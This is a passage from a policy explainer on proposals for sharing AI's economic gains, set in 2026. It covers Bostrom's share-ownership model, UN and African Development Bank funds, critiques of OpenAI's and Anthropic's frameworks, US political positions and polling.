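- Companies would place some data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

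Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so a project owned equally by all Americans would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for the American project, and it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership today.

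Both numbers are extremely high, and the woman in Senegal, who can't afford any shares, would own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. He adds that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy shares for them.

Senegal's government would struggle to buy enough AI shares to pay its people a useful amount. To pay each of its 19 million people $100 a year from a fund that spent 5% of its value each year, it would need $38 billion in shares, about as much as the country produces in a year. If it bought $100 million of shares and they rose tenfold, the fund could pay each person less than $3 a year. The government is already heavily in debt, so it would have to borrow even the $100 million, and it would lose money if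 AI shares kept falling.

Shares might not bring much influence either. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in a special class, which could include founders' shares, carry 1,000 each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but a founder would have to agree to that.

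His model also conflicts with Sanders's bill, which would transfer half of foreign shareholders' stakes to an American fund. A country that expected this would be foolish to invest. Congress could exempt foreign shareholders, but wealthy Americans would then have a reason to hold their shares through foreign companies.

Owning part of a company doesn't guarantee access to its products. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might restrict exports of advanced AI for security reasons, much as the United States briefly barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026. Foreign shareholders would still receive their part of the profits, so the shares would be most useful as insurance against being left out.

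Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence makes its owners so rich that giving away a tiny share of their wealth would be enough for everyone. He doesn't rely on this, because people and governments might behave differently after such a change. Recent foreign aid isn't encouraging, since rich countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in 2024 and several have since made large cuts.

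### International funds and pledges

Governments have agreed more readily on access to AI than on sharing its profits. In February 2026, they adopted a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Senegal, had endorsed it when India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published its list. The declaration takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to promote access to basic AI resources, but describes the charter as "voluntary and non-binding." It also mentions voluntary principles for retraining workers. The declaration commits no money and offers no income support, so the woman in Senegal could not claim anything under it.

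At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund, with a target of $3 billion, to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). That is less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. If all the money went to the cheapest token allowance priced earlier, at $12 per adult a year, it could cover 250 million adults for one year, or about 5% of adults in developing countries.

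Spending the money on shared computers and training would probably do more good, and $3 billion could substantially help universities that have almost no computing power. But the fund was only a proposal when Guterres announced it. Member states had agreed to a network for cooperating on AI skills and resources, the South Asian Herald (2026) reported.

A more practical effort has begun in Africa, where the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February and began moving it toward delivery in October (UNDP, 2026). It will start in five countries (Whitehead, 2026). The bank projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to African economies if its benefits are widely shared. This projection measures output and doesn't estimate how much would reach people who lose their jobs.

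Larger commitments would need support from the United States and China, which disagree about who should be in charge. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But that same month, a White House adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China has started its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to when it launched in July (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Competition between the two could bring poor countries better offers, but these may come with political conditions.

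### Does donated AI create dependence?

A government that runs its schools and clinics on a free foreign AI service would be in trouble if the supplier started charging or the supplier's home government cut off access. It would be in a weaker position than a paying customer, because a supplier loses little by ending a service it provides for free.

Free AI may also work badly for the people it is meant to help. In a November 2026 brief, the UN's scientific panel on AI found large gaps in performance in many less-used languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them (UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). The woman in Senegal could use a French chatbot, but many of her neighbors speak mainly Wolof. The panel recommends developing tests with native speakers so that countries can check how well a system works before relying on it.

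The panel also found that countries don't have to build frontier models to benefit. AI designed for specific tasks in health and farming has already helped people, and a small model can identify crop diseases without being superintelligent. Open-weight models reduce dependence further because suppliers can't take them back, and a Senegalese university could adapt one to Wolof. The UN Development Programme is working with a Swiss foundation on software to help governments rely less on American and Chinese technology, according to *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an Axios story.

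The university would still depend on imported chips and a reliable electricity supply. None of this would replace the woman's $300 a month. A Wolof model could help her run a shop or treat a sick child, but it wouldn't give the French phone company any more reason to hire her back.

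## How have policymakers and critics judged the proposals?

Few critics of OpenAI's April paper dispute its premise that governments are unprepared for what AI may do to people's jobs. Most of the argument concerns who wrote the paper and whether it will lead to action. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* on the day the paper came out. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" and said the company had largely helped to define its own constraints. She still thought the paper deserved serious attention, as long as the conversation "does not end with the same company that started it."

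### Does OpenAI want these policies?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had little hope that OpenAI would do the years of political work that policies this large need, citing the paper's vagueness and timing. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." On this reading, OpenAI gets credit for bold ideas while Congress passes nothing that binds the company.

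The best evidence for his suspicion is SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that included CalCompute. It would also have required developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI's 2026 paper recommends audits, incident reporting and broader access to AI, which are much like the measures in the bill.

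Salvaggio also offers a kinder explanation: OpenAI may have objected to a state regulating AI, or to the bill's details. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and a company can honestly support audits while opposing a particular audit law. But if that was the reason, OpenAI should now be pushing hard for strong federal audits, and the outside evaluator in its own federal proposal could not block a release.

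SB 1047 covered safety and, through CalCompute, public access to a small extent. It didn't cover wage insurance, unemployment benefits or a public wealth fund, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill doesn't show that the company would oppose those too.

A more recent dispute concerns political spending by Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been its biggest donor and that many people see Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, as a force behind it. The committee has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who wrote the RAISE Act, his state's law on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports such laws, complained that the committee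 was attacking politicians for "pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing."

Calvin also accuses OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, including Encode, while California was debating SB 53, the state's later and milder law on frontier models. OpenAI has said it had legitimate questions about who was funding groups that took Musk's side.

Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, so his donations don't prove what the company wants. Leicht said a better plan would redirect the AI industry's political money and lobbying skill toward the paper's policies. Whether that happens would be a good test of OpenAI's sincerity. If Leading the Future began supporting candidates because they favored automatic unemployment benefits, the charge of "nihilism" would be hard to maintain.

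OpenAI says that it wants to start a debate, not settle one. When it announced its research grants in August, it wrote that "these choices should not be made by technology companies alone." From the more than 400 responses to its paper, OpenAI chose 14 projects, nine on economic opportunity and five on safety and resilience. They share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Several are working on questions the April paper left open:

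- The European Centre for International Political Economy will try to turn the "Right to AI" into a practical framework and compare ways for the public to own productive assets.
- The Tax Foundation will examine how AI could shift government revenue from wages toward profits and capital gains.
- The Centre for European Policy Studies will study who gains from AI in Europe and design adaptive safety nets for it.
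- Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents to simulate how households would respond to government payments, and check the results against what people did in the past.

Semafor noted that the American grant recipients come from across the political spectrum, so the grants are hard to dismiss as payment for agreement. But OpenAI still chose the projects, and $1 million is very little next to what the industry spends on elections.

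Other critics see a commercial motive in the larger plans. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of both companies would have a reason to help with all three. Crews, a free-market critic, cites *The Economist*'s observation that alarming people about AI can make commercial sense for the dominant firms.

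Gardels defended the paper most warmly, calling it more visionary and comprehensive than anything American policymakers had produced and urging them to adapt it to the general interest. Gardels thinks readers should be wary of anything a technology company proposes, but blames politicians for leaving a company to write the proposals. Calvin, despite his complaints, found the paper "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents.

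Gardels has the better approach to the ideas themselves, because who recommends wage insurance doesn't affect how well it works. OpenAI's motives matter more for the details it left open, because a company with a stake in those details shouldn't decide them.

### A list of ideas or a plan?

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy, agreed with OpenAI's diagnosis but had heard most of the remedies before. She told Goldman that "all of this was said" at nine forums on AI that the Senate held while she worked there in 2023 and 2024. She thinks the ideas aren't wrong, but that nobody has built the mechanisms to carry them out.

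That criticism is fair to OpenAI's paper but less fair to Anthropic's framework, which matches policies to specific unemployment rates. Brookings described Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. It had called the remedies in an essay by Amodei earlier in the year "only a sketch." Anthropic would turn to new taxes only after unemployment had passed historical peaks. *Fortune* nevertheless ran Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report on the framework under a flattering headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, which made the tax sound imminent.

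Brookings looked at the whole field in June, including ideas from politicians and academics, and found "a soup, not a plan." The proposals address different problems on very different time scales. Some would replace income for a few months, while others would change who owns the economy. Brookings sorts them into four types, which also makes it easier to see what each author has left out:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
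|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the replacement of workers | Anthropic's proposed limits at 10% unemployment |
| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | Tax credits for companies that retain staff |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm when people lose income | OpenAI's adaptive safety net |
| Shifts | Change the role of work or who owns wealth | Sanders's public fund |

None of OpenAI's eleven economic ideas is mainly intended to slow AI down, which is unsurprising because OpenAI sells the technology. This is still a serious gap, since most of the other measures take years to set up and slowing AI down would allow more time for that.

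Brookings wants governments to use all four types of strategy. It singles out some less fashionable steps, such as training more nurses and electricians, because employers already need them and AI is less likely to replace them soon. It also warns that the United States spends less on training than other rich countries and gets poor results for the money. The weakness of this "all of the above" approach is that Congress has limited money and attention, and the approach doesn't establish which strategy to fund first.

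### The objection from the right

Crews, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks OpenAI's proposals would make the government too large and its citizens too dependent. He describes the Right to AI as part of an "unnerving caretaker attitude" that treats Americans as wards of the state. He argues that if AI makes the country much richer, fewer people should need Social Security, Medicaid or food assistance, so the government should plan to shrink these programs. OpenAI instead wants to make them quicker and more responsive, and to fund them with higher taxes on companies and investors.

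Crews's second argument is that companies that depend on government subsidies, standards and partnerships stop answering to customers. He calls this "misalignment by design," borrowing AI researchers' term for systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. He expects large firms to capture these arrangements with government and small ones to struggle with the paperwork. He would bar the federal government from subsidizing or directing private AI, restrict its own use of AI, especially for surveillance, and leave most risks to competition, contracts and private insurance.

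His second argument gets some support from the talks about a government stake in OpenAI, which were held while officials were deciding when the company could release its models. His first argument is much weaker, because national wealth reduces the need for benefits only if it reaches the people who would otherwise claim them. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all of the growth goes to owners of capital. Private insurance is also a poor substitute for unemployment benefits. The people most likely to buy it are those who expect to lose their jobs, and an insurer could go bankrupt if AI displaced many of its customers at once.

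Conservatives have attacked basic income in particular. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Corinth and Joshua Bandoch (2026) warned the incoming Democratic Congress against an "emerging Democratic–Big Tech alliance" on the subject. They argue that national payments would cost trillions of dollars a year, discourage work and bring back inflation. The effect on inflation would depend on how the government funded the payments. Borrowing would add to total spending and push prices up. Taxing some people to pay others would add much less to spending, although rents could still rise.

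Corinth works at the American Enterprise Institute, one of the organizations OpenAI is funding. OpenAI's paper did not propose a basic income, so his article doesn't attack the company, but it does show that the institute's scholars can still oppose an idea Altman has long found attractive.

### Labor's doubts

Unions and economists close to them tend to ask why the public should accept job losses at all. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, told Semafor that she was skeptical of government stakes in AI companies. The federation's AI agenda, published in October 2025, begins with stronger rights to bargain over new technology. A union contract might give workers a say before their employer replaces them, while a dividend check would compensate them only afterward.

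OpenAI wants workers to have a formal say in how employers use AI, but few workers have an organization to represent them. Fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, according to Brookings, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. Brookings calls this "the great mismatch." Without a union, a bookkeeper in an office of five could object to AI software, but her boss could ignore her.

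The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson would try to influence what kind of AI gets built. Brookings describes their proposals to use government purchasing, taxes and investment to reward AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them. They would also tax labor and capital more equally, so that a company would not save on tax by buying software instead of hiring someone. Like a robot tax, this could work well until AI did nearly everything better than people.

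### Does the package neglect loss of control?

Some AI safety researchers think that people planning for superintelligence should shift their attention from wages to human survival. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, unemployment benefits would be useless. That October, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

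OpenAI's paper addresses this danger, and nearly half of its ideas concern safety and oversight. Calvin thought its concrete suggestions on audits, incident reports and limits on governments were good. The disagreement is about whether companies should keep building superintelligence while these protections are missing. OpenAI would prepare society as companies develop it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would have them stop.

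OpenAI's record gives people a reason to doubt its promises here. Salvaggio recounts that the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The team received 1% to 2%, on aging hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it in 2024. He objects that OpenAI now wants governments to take on work it failed to fund. He also notes that OpenAI recommends giving the public structured ways to influence how AI systems behave, which it could do now without any new law.

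Even people who reject the most pessimistic forecasts have a reason to keep the two halves of the package together. Payments to voters are more popular than audits, and if Congress passed only the payments, its members might think they had dealt with AI.

### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration has been receptive to giving the public shares but hostile to a basic income. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, dismissed the idea of everyone living on government benefits as a fantasy of the left that was "not going to happen." Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who became Trump's labor secretary in 2025, made a more practical case in *America's AI boom is a jobs opportunity* (2026), arguing that electricians and pipefitters were earning six-figure incomes building data centers and power plants. Brookings agrees that construction is short of workers. But not every displaced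 office worker can become a pipefitter, and a finished data center needs far fewer workers than building it did.

Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Anthropic uses the same term for its capital accounts. Trump told reporters on June 10 that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, which he expected to make AI "very popular." Axios reported that some industry leaders also hope public ownership would improve AI's poor image.

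Trump's advisers disagreed about where to put government shares in AI companies. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The meeting with executives had not yet taken place, and most of the industry apart from OpenAI disliked the idea. Sacks, the former AI czar, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

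Democrats have been divided too. The campaign group MoveOn is collecting signatures for Sanders's bill. In Texas, the party's Senate nominee, James Talarico, put an "AI dividend" at the center of his economic platform. He told supporters that if AI companies were going to use people's ideas, "then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). But in November 2025, after Altman had begun discussing a government stake, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to White House officials to demand assurances that taxpayers would not rescue OpenAI. Quartz included her letter among the early warnings.

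Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split over AI regulation between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. A leading House Democrat had already undercut one bipartisan draft. House Democrats had also set up a panel, including Ted Lieu of California, to choose AI policies in case they won the majority.

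Other governments have shown interest in sharing the gains from AI, although few have gone as far as a bill. In South Korea, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizen dividend" funded by excess profits from AI, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. He suggested it as the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix approached valuations of a trillion dollars. A country without a leading AI model can therefore still have an AI windfall to share if its companies make something the AI industry needs. The American plan for government stakes could make foreign customers uneasy. Quartz compared the likely reaction to American suspicion of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei over its ties to the Chinese government.

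### What do voters think?

Americans are clearly worried about AI and jobs. Averaging several polls, Brookings found that about three quarters of adults fear job losses from it. That doesn't tell politicians which remedy people want, and the answer changes with the question:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Northeastern University, 2017 | Whether people supported a basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs because of AI | 48% yes, 52% no |
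| Pew Research Center, 2020 | Whether the federal government should pay all adult citizens about $1,000 a month, whether or not they work | 45% in favor, 54% opposed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Whether people were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently | 71% concerned |

The first two polls predate ChatGPT, so support for a basic income may have changed since then. Their questions also describe different people, since Gallup's brings to mind someone who lost a job through no fault of her own, while Pew's includes people who could work and choose not to. Weidinger (2026) argues in *Americans believe in work. The AI crowd hasn't gotten the memo* that the public still opposes "no-strings-attached" welfare and widely supports work requirements. That is a good warning to supporters of a basic income, but people who want benefit recipients to look for work may think differently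 if there is no work to find.

The November elections showed more clearly what people don't want. Weidinger (2026), in *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, counted 47 ballot measures on data centers that year, most of which would restrict building them. Voters sided with allowing a data center only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Places that hold such votes probably already have more opposition than others, but the results are still bad news for OpenAI's plan to expand the electricity grid for AI, for Chavez-DeRemer's construction jobs, and for anyone hoping to pay for benefits by taxing data centers.

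In an AP-NORC survey cited by Corinth, registered voters ranked the economy and the cost of living highest, about 15 percentage points above health care, the next issue. AI was not most voters' main concern. A candidate could present an AI dividend as help with the cost of living, but the election did not directly test support for one.

### What exists by December 2026

No part of the American packages has become federal law. Most activity so far has been either research funded by the companies that proposed the policies or state legislation on a narrower problem.

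| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy grants | 14 six-month projects, with results due in 2027 |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | An initial $200 million for policy trials and evaluations |
| Anthropic's fellowships | $150 million committed |
| State limits on replacing people with AI | Law in several states, for particular jobs or decisions |
| New York's FutureWorks Commission | Set up to recommend ways to protect workers |

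Anthropic's research fund is 200 times as large as OpenAI's cash grants. It could pay for studies that OpenAI's grants can't, such as a randomized trial of wage insurance for younger office workers, the group for whom there is the least evidence. Giving 5,000 people an average of $10,000 each would cost $50 million, plus the cost of running the trial.

States have mostly passed laws that restrict the use of AI in particular jobs and decisions. Illinois prohibits using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California requires human judgment in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will cover a treatment, and both Democratic and Republican states have passed similar laws. These laws protect patients and students as well as workers, which probably made them easier to pass. They don't protect workers such as bookkeepers, because few people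 mind whether a person or a machine does a shop's accounts.

The Democratic victory in November improved the prospects for some of the federal bills. Senator Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles unemployment insurance, so he should be well placed to advance his plan for longer benefits when the new Congress meets in January. Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill. Either bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, and Sanders's is unlikely to get them because it would take half of every large AI company.

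A milder form of public shares has a better chance, since some politicians in both parties like the idea. The parties would still have to agree on what to do with the money. PYMNTS expects Democrats to want it for health care, education and housing, and Republicans to prefer income tax cuts, which would do very little for people who had lost their income.
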